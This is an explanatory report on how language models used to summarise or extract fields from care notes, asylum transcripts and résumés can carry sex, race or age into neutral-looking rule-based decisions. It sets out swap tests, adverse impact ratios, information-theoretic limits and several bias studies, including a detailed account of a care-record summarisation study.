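# How Language-Model Preprocessing Carries Protected Attributes into Rule-Based Decisions

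## Background: from documents to fields to rules

Public bodies and employers keep much of what they know about people in prose, such as care assessments, interview transcripts, letters and résumés. The rules they use to make decisions about those people usually require structured fields, such as a level of need or an occupation code. For decades, clerks and caseworkers converted the prose into these fields. Organisations now give part of that job to large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. In this report, "preprocessing" means using such a model to summarise, extract or normalise material before anyone makes a decision.

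Discrimination can occur when information about a person's sex, race, age or disability passes through the model into the material it prepares, and a rule that mentions none of these attributes then acts on that information. This report covers models that prepare inputs rather than models that make the decision. A model that ranks job applicants or recommends a refusal raises related problems, but in that case an auditor at least knows which step to examine.

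Most of the examples come from three settings. In social care, *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) describes organisations in the US and UK using language models to summarise long case notes and write up recorded conversations. In asylum casework, the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a British pilot in which a model summarised interview transcripts for the officials who decide claims. In recruitment, the nearest well-documented case is a research project, *JobHop v2* (Johary, Bied and colleagues, 2026), which turned résumés from the Flemish public employment service into about 355,000 structured career histories.

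### One case, start to finish

Mrs Smith is 87, has reduced mobility and cannot move about her one-bedroom flat on her own. These details come from an example sentence in Rickman's study. The study used real notes from a London local authority, where social workers had written a "pen portrait" of each person's needs. Suppose the social worker adds that Mrs Smith sometimes forgets meals and needs help with washing. The rest of the example, including the points rule, is invented.

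A language model first cuts the note down to a short paragraph. A second prompt has the model fill in a form from that paragraph, and the form comes back with "mobility: severe limitation", "memory: some limitation" and "washing: some limitation". Each of these is a field, a named slot with a value that a rule can read. Ordinary software then applies the rule, meaning a fixed, written condition that turns fields into an outcome. This one gives 0 points for no limitation, 2 for some and 4 for severe:

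```
total = points(mobility) + points(memory) + points(washing)
if total >= 8: eligible for home care
otherwise: not eligible
```

Mrs Smith scores 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 and gets her home care. If the summary had kept "reduced mobility" but dropped the part about the flat, it would still have contained nothing false, but the form would quite likely have recorded "mobility: some limitation". Her total would then have been 6, and the same rule, again applied correctly, would have given her no home care.

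### Summarising, extracting, normalising

A language model does all three jobs the same way. It receives the instructions and the document as one string of tokens (words or parts of words), computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the string and repeats. Every token in the note, including "Mrs" and "she" as well as "cannot" and "flat", can therefore change the probability of every token in the output.

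When it summarises, the model composes new text from the old. It usually isn't given a complete list of facts to keep, so what it keeps depends on the prompt, patterns from training and the length allowed. Rickman summarised each note, 200 to 500 words long, at six length settings. At the shortest, 50 tokens or roughly 40 words, most of the note has to be left out. The model can also reword what it keeps, for example by changing "cannot" to "has difficulty". Older summarising tools mostly copied whole sentences from the source or inserted database entries into a template, so they could leave out information but had little scope for changing the tone of what remained.

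In extraction, the model fills in a form by returning a value for each field listed in the prompt. Johary and colleagues, who print their whole prompt, tell the model to "extract only what is explicitly present" and to enter a dash where information is missing. For each job, they request both the title exactly as written and a standardised title, which the model has to infer. The same form can therefore hold both copied and inferred values. Johary and colleagues kept both titles, so a reader can compare them, which would not be possible if they had kept only the standardised title.

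Keyword software does the same job by looking for strings on a list. A program that searches care notes for "wheelchair" misses "cannot mobilise independently" and wrongly counts "declined a wheelchair" as a match. But anyone can read the list, and changing "Mrs" to "Mr" cannot alter the result unless one of those words is on it.

Language models improve on rule-based software, which Johary and colleagues say could not approach the same scale or accuracy. Their best model came within 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points of the rate at which human annotators agreed with one another. About 12.6% of the résumés failed to produce valid machine-readable output on the first pass, but a retry recovered all of them. These results provide little evidence about fairness, because a record with the wrong job in it can still be in a valid format, and an average accuracy can hide errors that fall mostly on one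 group.

Normalisation means mapping varied wording to a standard form. For occupations, Johary and colleagues used ESCO, a European classification with about 3,000 entries at its most detailed level. A commercial classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) proposed a code from the job title and description, and the pipeline accepted the code if the classifier's confidence was above 0.45. Otherwise, the pipeline tried again with the language model's standardised title and a stricter threshold of 0.85. It labelled the remaining 6.9% of job entries "unknown".

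The same pipeline converted education levels with a lookup table, in which "Doctoraat" becomes PhD and "Hogeschool" becomes Bachelor. The table also puts primary schooling and "other degrees" together under "None", which could disadvantage someone with an unfamiliar foreign qualification. Older methods can therefore cause problems too, but a person can find this one in a minute by reading the table, and no such table exists for what the language model does.

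### Why the rule looks neutral

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, age or disability. The list depends on the statute. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which governs employment, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Separate US laws cover age and disability.

A proxy is a value that looks neutral but carries information about a protected attribute. The résumé form in *JobHop v2* has a field for full-time or part-time work. In most countries more women than men work part time, so a rule that gave points for full-time years would tend to favour men without mentioning sex. The form also records a person's native language, which is a fair clue to national origin. Both fields are accurate and have ordinary uses, but they can still be proxies.

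Lawyers have long known that a neutrally worded rule can still discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants. The US Supreme Court held that Title VII also covers practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, quotes this passage but takes a narrow view of the principle.

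In *Griggs*, the problem was the requirement itself, which anyone could read. Mrs Smith's points rule is harder to fault because it treats identical fields identically, and mobility is plainly relevant to whether a person needs care at home. The code contains no error for an auditor to find. But it starts from fields that already exist. Whether men and women with the same difficulty walking get the same value in the mobility field depends on earlier processing, which the code does not show.

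Inspecting the prompt and the model helps only a little. The prompt probably does not mention sex either, and the model has too many parameters, the numerical settings that training produces, for anyone to check by eye. Even the small models in Rickman's study, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, have 7 and 8 billion. The practical way to learn how such a model treats two groups is to run it and compare its outputs.

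### The same person with one thing changed

That comparison needs a standard. Rickman uses counterfactual fairness, a definition from Kusner and colleagues. A system is fair to an individual, on this view, if its output would have been the same had only the protected attribute been different. In symbols:

$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a} = y \mid A = a, X = x) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'} = y \mid A = a, X = x)$$

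Here Ŷ is the system's output, A is the protected attribute, X is everything else known about the person, and the arrow means "set to". If a person's protected attribute is *a* and their other characteristics are *x*, the probability that the system outputs *y* for them must equal the probability that it would output *y* if the attribute were set to *a′* and the rest stayed as it was. This must hold for every possible output and every alternative value of the attribute. For example, Mrs Smith must have the same chance of being classed as "eligible" as a Mr Smith with the same needs, the same flat and the same forgotten meals.

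The formula compares probabilities, which matters because a language model can give different answers to the same input on different runs. One mismatch between the outputs for Mr and Mrs Smith therefore proves very little. The difference has to exceed the noise floor, the amount by which outputs vary across repeated runs of the same input.

A swap test applies the idea by running the same document twice, with only the protected attribute or its signal changed, and comparing the outputs. Rickman had Llama 3 rewrite whole notes so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", "woman" became "man" and "her" became "his". He then discarded any pair whose sentence or word counts differed, ignoring gendered words. He excluded some notes from the start, such as those recording a history of mastectomy or domestic violence, because they do not describe a comparable situation once the pronouns change. The 2,030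 notes of sufficient length yielded 617 usable pairs.

Because the method holds the writing fixed, it cannot detect any difference in how social workers describe men's and women's difficulties. Such a difference would carry over into both versions of the note. The method can isolate the software's contribution, which is the issue here.

The tester must also decide what to compare. Rickman points out that the formula was designed for outputs such as insurance premiums, which can be compared by subtraction. Two summaries can differ in dozens of ways, most of them trivial. When a rule is applied after the summary, the tester can also compare the fields and the final outcomes, and the three comparisons may give different results. The summaries may differ while the fields stay the same, or a field may change without moving the total across the threshold. In Mrs Smith's case, one field drops from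 4 points to 2 and she loses the care package.

### Comparing groups

Swap tests compare two versions of one person. The other common measure, the adverse impact ratio, compares outcomes across real groups. It is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by that of the most favoured group. The standard worked example comes from *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. An employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%), so the ratio is 30 divided by 60, or 0.5.

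American agencies have generally treated a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, so this employer would need to explain its ratio. The 1979 document describes the four-fifths figure as a "rule of thumb", not a legal definition. Under the guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (EEOC, 2024), a smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not if it is based on very few people. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic groups but do not apply to the separate American laws on age and disability.

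The future of the Uniform Guidelines is in doubt. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that they were unconstitutional, although they were still in effect. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the federal government's personnel office removed them from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July. The EEOC has planned to rescind the guidelines themselves, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency scheduled the final step for November 2026, with effect from January 2027. Rescission would leave Title VII in place, including its provisions on practices with unequal effects.

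In a pipeline like Mrs Smith's, the ratio alone can't identify the cause of a gap. If women qualify for home care at 70% of the men's rate, the model may have understated their needs, or the women who applied may have needed less help. Calculating the ratio on swapped pairs removes this ambiguity. The male and female versions in each pair have identical needs by construction, so any gap larger than the noise floor must come from the software.

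The opposite error is also possible, because under the guidelines agencies look first at the selection process as a whole. If the overall result shows no adverse impact, they do not usually expect an employer to examine the separate parts. A model that marks women down at the extraction step could therefore go unexamined for years if a later step favoured them by about as much.

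## How a protected attribute reaches a field that the rule reads

When a language model fills in a form using only a case note, the form can't reveal more about a person's sex or race than the note does. This follows from the data processing inequality, but the guarantee offers much less protection than one might hope.

### What preprocessing can and cannot add

Let A be the protected attribute, X the document and F the field. The mutual information between A and X measures how much reading the document reduces uncertainty about the attribute, averaged over everyone whose documents go through the pipeline:

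$$I(A;X) = H(A) - H(A \mid X)$$

H(A) is the uncertainty about A before reading X, and H(A|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. If half the applicants are men and half are women, H(A) is 1 bit. Notes that always contain "Mr" or "Mrs" remove all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is also 1 bit. If the notes contained no clue to sex, it would be 0.

The data-processing inequality says that if the pipeline computes F from X alone, then

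$$I(A;F) \le I(A;X)$$

The proof is short. There are two ways to split up what the document and the field together reveal about the attribute:

$$I(A;X) + I(A;F \mid X) = I(A;F) + I(A;X \mid F)$$

The second term on the left is what the field adds for someone who has already read the document, which is zero because the field came from the document. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(A;F) can't exceed I(A;X). *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* notes that the inequality also holds for randomised processing, so it covers a model that picks its words partly at random. It also holds regardless of the model's training. A model may have learned which surnames are common in which ethnic groups, but it can only use that knowledge on a surname in the document.

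The limit I(A;X) is guaranteed only when the model computes the field from X alone. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the subject, says that information shrinks "in the absence of additional information sources". Real pipelines often have such sources. A case-management system may put the applicant's title, date of birth or postcode in a header above the note, or add earlier letters from the same file. If M is this extra material, the limit becomes I(A;X,M). Removing names from the notes therefore achieves very little if they remain in the header.

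A document alone often reveals a good deal about a person's protected attributes, and software can detect signs that people miss. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) reports that a classifier recovered patients' race from clinical notes with an AUC of 0.83. (AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random note from one group above a random note from the other, so 0.5 is guessing.) With the 25 most predictive words for each race removed, the AUC was still 0.73. Physicians who tried to guess patients' race were right 54% of the time. The predictive words included "hypertension" and "asthma", which have to stay in a medical record. So notes may still reveal race even if a reviewer finds no sign of it.

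The inequality also assumes an ideal reader, able to extract everything the text contains. A points rule is nothing like that. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version of mutual information for limited readers. They fix a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use, and write H_V for the lowest average prediction error (measured as negative log-likelihood) that any predictor in the set can achieve. Usable information is then the drop in that error when the reader gets to see the data:

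$$I_V(X \to A) = H_V(A \mid \varnothing) - H_V(A \mid X)$$

Processing can increase this quantity. Their example is an encrypted message, which contains everything the plain text does, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it until someone decrypts it.

The rule in Mrs Smith's case can read only three fields, so it cannot use a prose note, however much the note reveals about sex. Once a model has turned the note into "mobility: some limitation", any link between that value and sex can affect her total. Preprocessing can therefore discard nearly all the information about sex and still do harm if what remains ends up in a field that earns points.

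Fields can also reveal more about a protected attribute together than separately. The German credit dataset used in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) contains no single women applying for car loans. Any applicant in that dataset who is single and wants a car loan is therefore a man, though neither fact alone determines an applicant's sex.

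The attribute can get from the document into a field in roughly four ways: the model can copy it, infer it, make more errors for one group, or describe one group differently. These overlap, and the output alone often won't show which one occurred.

### Carry-over

In carry-over, the model copies the attribute, or a marker of it, into its output. For example, "Mrs" may stay in a summary that is then used to fill in the form. The marker can also become a field itself, such as "years of experience: 50", which indicates age.

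In *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)*, Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma (2026) measured how often models reveal personal attributes that a task does not call for. They wrote synthetic personal profiles, each containing an age, an ethnicity, a location or an occupation, and gave them to eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with a range of tasks. On tasks that did not need the attribute, 26% of outputs revealed it. The figure rose to 38% when the prompt set no limit on disclosure. On tasks about hiring, credit, housing and similar decisions, it averaged 24% but differed widely by attribute, with 39.1% for age and 5.2% for race and ethnicity.

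The task made a large difference. These are some of the rates with no limit on disclosure:

| Task | Attribute | Outputs revealing it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the profile as a concise self-introduction | Age | 85.2% |
| Write a hiring recommendation | Age | 78.5% |
| Write a hiring recommendation | Race or ethnicity | 39.0% |
| Summarise professional strengths in three bullet points | Race or ethnicity | 22.7% |
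| List the technical skills mentioned | Age | 5.9% |

Of these tasks, listing technical skills is the closest to extraction, and it revealed age far less often than open-ended rewriting did. This is mildly encouraging for pipelines that fill in a form from a document without summarizing it first.

In the hiring, credit and similar tasks, 62% of the outputs that revealed an attribute did so only indirectly, through facts that let a reader infer it. For example, GPT-5-mini described a 75-year-old candidate as having "over five decades of professional practice". A search for her age would find nothing, but if a form records 50 years of experience and a rule for junior posts rejects anyone with more than 20, the rule will exclude her and almost everyone else her age.

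When Fujita and colleagues told the models that they could include specific details where relevant, exposure of the attribute on tasks to which it was irrelevant rose from 38% to 75%. A summarisation prompt could easily include such an instruction. Forbidding the attribute helped but didn't always work. One model, told not to reveal a 40-year-old man's age, left it out of its suggested rewrite but quoted the original sentence, including the age, just above, and a pipeline would pass both to the next step.

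A separate language model scored the outputs in this study. Its scores matched those of human annotators on about 87% of outputs, and a second judge model produced a figure of 31% instead of 26%. The benchmark also counts mentions, which cause harm only if a later step acts on them.

### Inference

Even if the document never states the attribute, the model may infer it from a name, an address or a way of writing, and let that affect how it fills in the form. Suppose a tenant writes a letter in African American English and the model enters "written communication: weak". A housing rule that deducts a point for weak communication then costs the tenant a point, though neither the letter nor the rule mentions race.

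Models can certainly make such inferences from names. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, gave six models the names and counties of registered voters in Florida and North Carolina, where voters report their own race. Each state's sample had 10,000 people, divided equally among white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. The comparison was with BISG, the standard American method, which combines census data on surnames with the racial make-up of the area. In Florida, Google's Gemini 3 Flash was right 83.8% of the time and BISG 68.2%. (The paper's abstract gives 84.7% for the model, but that comes from a subsample of 300 people on which BISG scored 79.8%.)

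The gap was widest for Black voters. Gemini identified 81.7% of them in Florida and BISG 48.8%, probably because BISG ignores first names. Location added little to Gemini's accuracy, which fell by one percentage point without the county. In the small subsample, a postcode did no better than a county. Two of the six models did worse than Gemini, scoring 70.5% and 62.3% in Florida, close to BISG or below it.

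Many kinds of software, not just large language models, can extract this information from a name. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) found that a small neural network trained on voter files correctly classified 78.5% of 17,998 North Carolina voters, more than any of the three language models in the study. A language model in a preprocessing pipeline differs mainly in that nobody instructed it to classify people.

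Both studies asked the model to infer ethnicity, however, so they show that it can, which is weaker than showing that it does so while filling in a form about something else. The best evidence on that point comes from hiring decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took anonymised résumés and added a line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). When the prompt included a real company's description, the models recommended more interviews for the candidates from the historically Black colleges.

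The models were probably treating the college partly as a sign of race. Karvonen and Marks had separately located a pattern in the models' internal activity that distinguished Black from white names, and neutralising that pattern reduced the college effect too. Differences in prestige alone would not easily explain that reduction. The bias also ran in the opposite direction from what many people would have guessed. In a related test, the researchers examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic signal, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Asking a model to explain its field values is therefore unlikely to expose this kind of inference.

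The evidence on dialect is further from an actual decision. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, gave ten open-weight models 260 sentences, each in four varieties of English with the same meaning, and measured the probability each model assigned to adjectives describing a tenant, neighbour or roommate. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English. Compared with standard American English, standard Nigerian English was associated with more favourable adjectives for tenants but less favourable ones for roommates, so the bias was not against Nigerian varieties in general. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that this kind of bias grows when the prompt names the dialect. Whether these tendencies in word choice would change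 a particular field depends on how much judgement the form allows.

### Errors and omissions

Unfamiliar phrasing alone can also lead the model to make more mistakes with one group's documents, or to leave more out, even if the model has inferred nothing about the group.

A sentiment label such as "negative" is a fairly direct example, because it is already a field that a rule can read. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes tests of six open-weight models on tweets in African American English and standard English versions of the same tweets. Depending on the model, 15% to 53% of the pairs received different labels. Translation accounts for some of this, since a language model produced the standard versions and may have changed their meaning. The paper therefore recalculates the figure using only tweets whose label stayed the same after translation into standard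 English and back. For the most consistent model, Google's Gemma 3, disagreement fell only from about 15% to 13%. A complaints system that gave priority to "negative" messages would inherit these differences, although the percentages don't show which dialect's speakers would be disadvantaged.

An "unknown" value can also be a proxy for a protected attribute, because a model may return it more often for some groups than for others. In the voter study by Pipal and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no usable answer for half the people. It left 75.0% of Black voters and 67.5% of white voters unlabelled, but only 18.2% of Hispanic voters. It also answered "unknown" more often for older Black voters than for younger ones. Some of this reflects safety training that discourages models from stating anyone's race, so the rates would not apply to a field such as mobility.

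A rule has to handle blank fields somehow, and often it uses a default that a programmer chose and nobody thought of as policy. In the home-care rule, a blank could count as 0 points, send the case to a person or stop the program. If it counts as 0, a model that misses mobility details more often in one group's notes will cause more refusals in that group, even if every value it records is correct.

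### Wording

Summaries can be free of errors and still describe the same need differently for two people. Suppose a man and a woman both need someone's arm to get to the bathroom. One summary says he "cannot walk unaided" and the other says she "manages short distances with support". Both are true, but if a second prompt asks the model to choose between "some" and "severe", the answers will probably differ. Rickman's care-record study tested for differences of this kind.

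A protected attribute can also reach the field through dialect. Five of the six models in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* favored a standard English continuation of "But I ain't doing no dishes" over a fluent one in the same dialect. Putting everyone's statement into standard English removes an obvious marker of race, but it requires more rewriting of statements in dialect. Any rewriting can make a claim stronger or weaker, so the group whose speech differs most from the standard is more exposed to changes in meaning.

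### A hypothetical example with 2,000 applicants

In a hypothetical example, a council assesses 1,000 men and 1,000 women for home care, and 400 people in each group have a severe need. Of the people with severe needs, the model records "severe" for 95% of the men and 85% of the women. It never records "severe" for anyone else. The rule grants care to everyone recorded as "severe".

| | Men | Women |
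|---|---|---|
| Assessed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With severe need | 400 | 400 |
| Recorded as "severe" and granted care | 380 | 340 |
| With severe need but refused | 20 | 60 |

The adverse impact ratio is 34% divided by 38%, or 0.895, which is above the four-fifths threshold. The gap of four percentage points is also not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p is about 0.06), even with 2,000 people.

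An applicant's sex can barely be predicted from the field. Men make up 52.8% of the "severe" records, compared with 50% of applicants. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes measuring a field's proxy capacity as the largest share that one group makes up of the records with any single value, which here is also 52.8%. Someone who guessed "man" for every "severe" record and "woman" for the rest would be right 52% of the time. The mutual information between sex and the field is about 0.001 bits, out of a possible 1.

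Yet the rule wrongly refuses care to 60 women and 20 men, so a woman with a severe need is three times as likely to be wrongly refused as a man with one. The checks miss this because they compare all the men with all the women, and 1,200 of the 2,000 applicants had no severe need that the model could overlook. Among the 800 who did, the rule approves 95% of the men and 85% of the women, a difference far too large to be chance. But the council can't identify those 800 from its own records, because the 80 people it wrongly refused look the same there as the 1,200 it rightly refused. To detect the difference, it would need a separate assessment of need or a swap test.

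Even with the right comparison, mutual information is a poor guide to the harm done to the 60 women. Among the 800 people with severe needs, sex and the field share only about 0.02 bits, which means only that the field would be nearly useless for guessing an applicant's sex.

### From one word to a refusal

Mrs Smith lost her home care because one downgraded field took her total below the threshold of 8. Someone with severe limitations in all three fields would have kept their care after the same change, because their total would have fallen from 12 to 10. Each step down removes 2 points, so downgrading one field by one step affects the outcome only for people with exactly 8. If the model wrongly downgrades a field for 10% of eligible women, whatever their totals, and a quarter of eligible women have exactly 8 points, then 2.5% of eligible women lose their care. The same model with the same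 error rate could do much more damage in a council with many borderline applicants than in one with few.

Organisations that want repeatable results usually set the model to return the most likely value, which gives the model a threshold of its own. Suppose it gives "severe" a probability of 55% and "some" 45% for Mr Smith's note, and the reverse for Mrs Smith's otherwise identical note. The difference is only ten percentage points, but the form will say "severe" for him and "some" for her, so he scores 8 and she scores 6. Running the model again will normally give the same answers. A caseworker who saw the probabilities might have treated both cases as borderline and telephoned to ask, but the form records only the chosen word.

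## Summaries of care records and official cases

A woman can lose her home care if a model's summary makes her mobility problem sound milder than it is. Rickman used real care notes to test whether models do this more to women than to men, and the results differed by model. Summaries by Google's Gemma mentioned men's health problems more often than women's and described them more bluntly. Summaries of the same notes by Meta's Llama 3 did not differ by sex.

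### Four models and 617 pairs of notes

Social workers wrote the notes between 2010 and 2020 for 361 women and 256 men, whose mean age was 82.5. Four models summarised a male and a female version of each note at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries (617 × 2 × 4 × 6). Two of the models, Gemma and Llama 3, date from 2024. Rickman included two from 2019, Google's T5 and Meta's BART, as benchmarks because earlier research had found gender bias in them.

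He first measured sentiment, or how positive a text sounds, with two programs, Regard and SiEBERT, that score sentences from 0 to 1. He dropped a third program because it scored the male and female versions of the original notes differently. Gemma's summaries of women scored higher than its summaries of men, by 0.007 on Regard and 0.042 on SiEBERT, and both gaps were statistically significant. Llama 3's summaries of men scored higher, by 0.002 and 0.006, but neither gap was significant. A more positive tone can disadvantage a care applicant if it makes her difficulties sound milder. But sentiment is a crude measure for care notes, and the two programs' scores were barely correlated (0.09).

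Next he counted words on four themes in the summaries. The male and female versions of the original notes used these words equally often, so any difference in the counts came from the summarising.

| Terms counted | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
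| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used 4.7% more physical-health terms and 8.1% more mental-health terms in its summaries for men than in those for women. It wrote 3,702 summaries for each sex, with an average of about 4.1 physical-health terms per summary for men and 3.9 for women. The average difference is small, and most summaries may have omitted nothing important.

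Gemma's summaries used 34 words significantly more often for one sex, compared with 21 for BART, two for T5 and none for Llama 3. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, "complex" 167 and 105 times, and "disabled" 18 times and once. It used "despite" more for women, 753 times compared with 478 for men, often in sentences about how well a woman was managing. The largest difference was in the word "text", which appeared 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men, because Gemma tended to begin a woman's summary by describing the document and a man's by describing the man. An opening like "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs" takes up a good part of a 40-word summary.

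Some words don't fit the pattern, since Gemma also used "able" more for men and "needs" more for women. One pair of summaries describes an 84-year-old living alone. Gemma wrote that the man had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". For the woman, it wrote "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." If a form-filling prompt received only these two summaries, different values for mobility would be justified, and the man would score more points. Rickman picked such pairs to illustrate the differences, so they are more striking than a typical pair.

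He distinguishes inclusion bias, where the model includes different information for men and women, from linguistic bias, where it describes the same information in different words. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "health complications", so her summary omitted all three diagnoses. In another, the man was "unable to meet his needs at home", while the woman "requires assistance with daily living activities", which conveys the same need more mildly. Inclusion bias is harder to repair later in the pipeline. An extraction step with a careful prompt might treat "unable" and "requires assistance" alike, but it cannot recover a diagnosis missing from the summary if that is the only text it receives.

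Rickman checked whether the models had made up diagnoses, which could have explained the man's longer list, by searching all the notes and summaries for 54 medical terms. The four models invented a term 18 times in almost 1.6 million opportunities. Gemma's summaries of men were therefore mostly accurate, while its summaries of women left things out.

### How far the care study can be trusted

Llama 3, which did best in the study, also helped make the test material. Before swapping the sexes, it copied out every note and corrected the spelling and punctuation. It therefore summarised text it had already tidied, which may have made its task easier than Gemma's. Rickman does not list this among the study's limitations. It probably doesn't explain Gemma's results, since Gemma's male and female inputs matched, but it makes Llama 3's results slightly less certain. Rickman also repeated the test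 on about 400 artificial case notes and again found differences for Gemma and none for Llama 3.

Each summary came from a single run at the model's default settings, so a difference within one pair may be due to chance. The totals over thousands of summaries are much less affected by chance.

Nobody made a care decision from these summaries, which is the larger gap in the evidence. Rickman argues that the summaries could affect how quickly a care manager acts or how much care someone gets, and he thinks it would be optimistic to expect a face-to-face assessment to correct the impression entirely. That is plausible, but the study did not measure it. The study also did not turn the summaries into data fields. Both newer models were small, and the notes were much shorter than a full care record, partly because the secure computer holding the records had limited memory.

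### A Dutch test that went on to the decision

In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) followed their summaries through to an artificial decision. They worked with UWV, the Dutch agency for employment and social security, and tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

They began with 70 invented requests of about 120 words each, which gave arguments for and against approving something such as welfare, housing, a visa or a mortgage. They inserted 36 different people into each request, covering every combination of three ages (25, 45 and 65), two sexes and six backgrounds (Dutch, Turkish, Moroccan, European-American, African-American and Mexican). Each person appeared in five versions, one that stated sex and background and four that only hinted at them through a name. They used two languages and seven wordings of the instructions, six of which were meant to reduce bias, for a total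 of 70 × 36 × 5 × 2 × 7 = 176,400 summary prompts.

After the model summarised a request, a script masked all the demographic words in the summary, such as those identifying an applicant as a 65-year-old Turkish woman. The model then used the masked summary to answer yes or no to the original request, and Huijzer and Chen recorded the probability it gave to "yes". If the woman's summary still received a lower probability, the model must have chosen or worded the facts in it less favourably.

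When the same models decided directly from the full request, with sex and background stated, they favoured women, younger people and African Americans. These preferences almost vanished in decisions based on the masked summaries. Of the regressions' 64 comparisons with the reference group, 65-year-old European-American men, only one was statistically significant, a small advantage for 25-year-olds in GPT-3.5's English summaries. At the 5% level, about three of 64 would be expected to be significant by chance alone, and Huijzer and Chen accept that this result may be due to chance. Their results section places it among the prompts that used names, but their conclusion places it among those that stated the attributes. Where a request was evenly balanced, the largest estimated difference between groups was about 2.5 percentage points on the summaries, compared with about 10 in the direct decisions.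 The summaries' length, sentiment and overlap with the original text also hardly varied between groups.

### Why both studies can be right

Finding no bias in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o is consistent with finding it in Gemma, because models can behave quite differently. Rickman found bias in Gemma but not in Llama 3, although both were released in the same year and were given identical notes.

The tasks differed too. A model has little to drop from a 120-word request, whereas Rickman's longer notes sometimes had to fit into about 40 words. The Dutch study's yes-or-no question was also fairly insensitive to wording. In the direct-decision test, only 10 to 29 of the 70 requests, depending on the model, language and kind of signal, had an average probability of "yes" between 5% and 95%. The answer to the others was so clear that a softer phrase could barely have changed that probability. Mrs Smith's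 form requires a much narrower judgement, whether her mobility limitation is "some" or "severe", so the choice between "unable" and "requires assistance" matters a great deal.

Huijzer and Chen masked the summaries to isolate the effect of their content. The masking removed every "Mrs" and "she" before the next step, whereas an ordinary pipeline would leave them in. Since the same models favoured some groups when the input showed who was applying, a pipeline that passed unmasked summaries to a second prompt might well produce the bias that the masked test did not find.

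However, many of Gemma's differences may be harmless. It used "unable" 97 more times for men than for women across 3,702 summaries, and in some of those cases the form would have come out the same. Researchers could settle this fairly easily by running Rickman's pairs through an extraction prompt and a points rule and counting how many outcomes changed, but neither study did so. Until someone does, the care study gives a council good reason to test the model it plans to use, though not to assume that the model will fail, given the Dutch results.

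### What swapped documents leave out

Both studies changed only a label and kept everything else fixed, so neither could detect whether a model handles one group's way of telling a story worse than another's. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) instead used 154 real interviews, averaging about 3,500 words, in which Black and white Americans described their lives as if they were chapters of a book. Three small open models, two versions of Llama and one of Qwen, each summarised every interview five times.

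The summaries reused the interviewees' own words about equally for all groups, but their closeness in meaning to the original, as measured automatically by BERTScore, differed. In one Llama model, white men's summaries were closer to the original than those of Black men and women. In the other, they were closer than white women's. In Qwen, Black men's summaries were the furthest from the original. These comparisons can't show that the models reacted to race or sex, because the interviewees told different life stories and some may be harder to summarise than others.

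In a part of the study that comes closer to a swap test, Subbiah and colleagues summarised the same interviews again with a sentence added to the prompt saying that the speaker was, for example, a Black man. All three models became less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth among Black men's core values when given that label. One Llama model listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. Since the interviews had not changed, the label must have caused these shifts.

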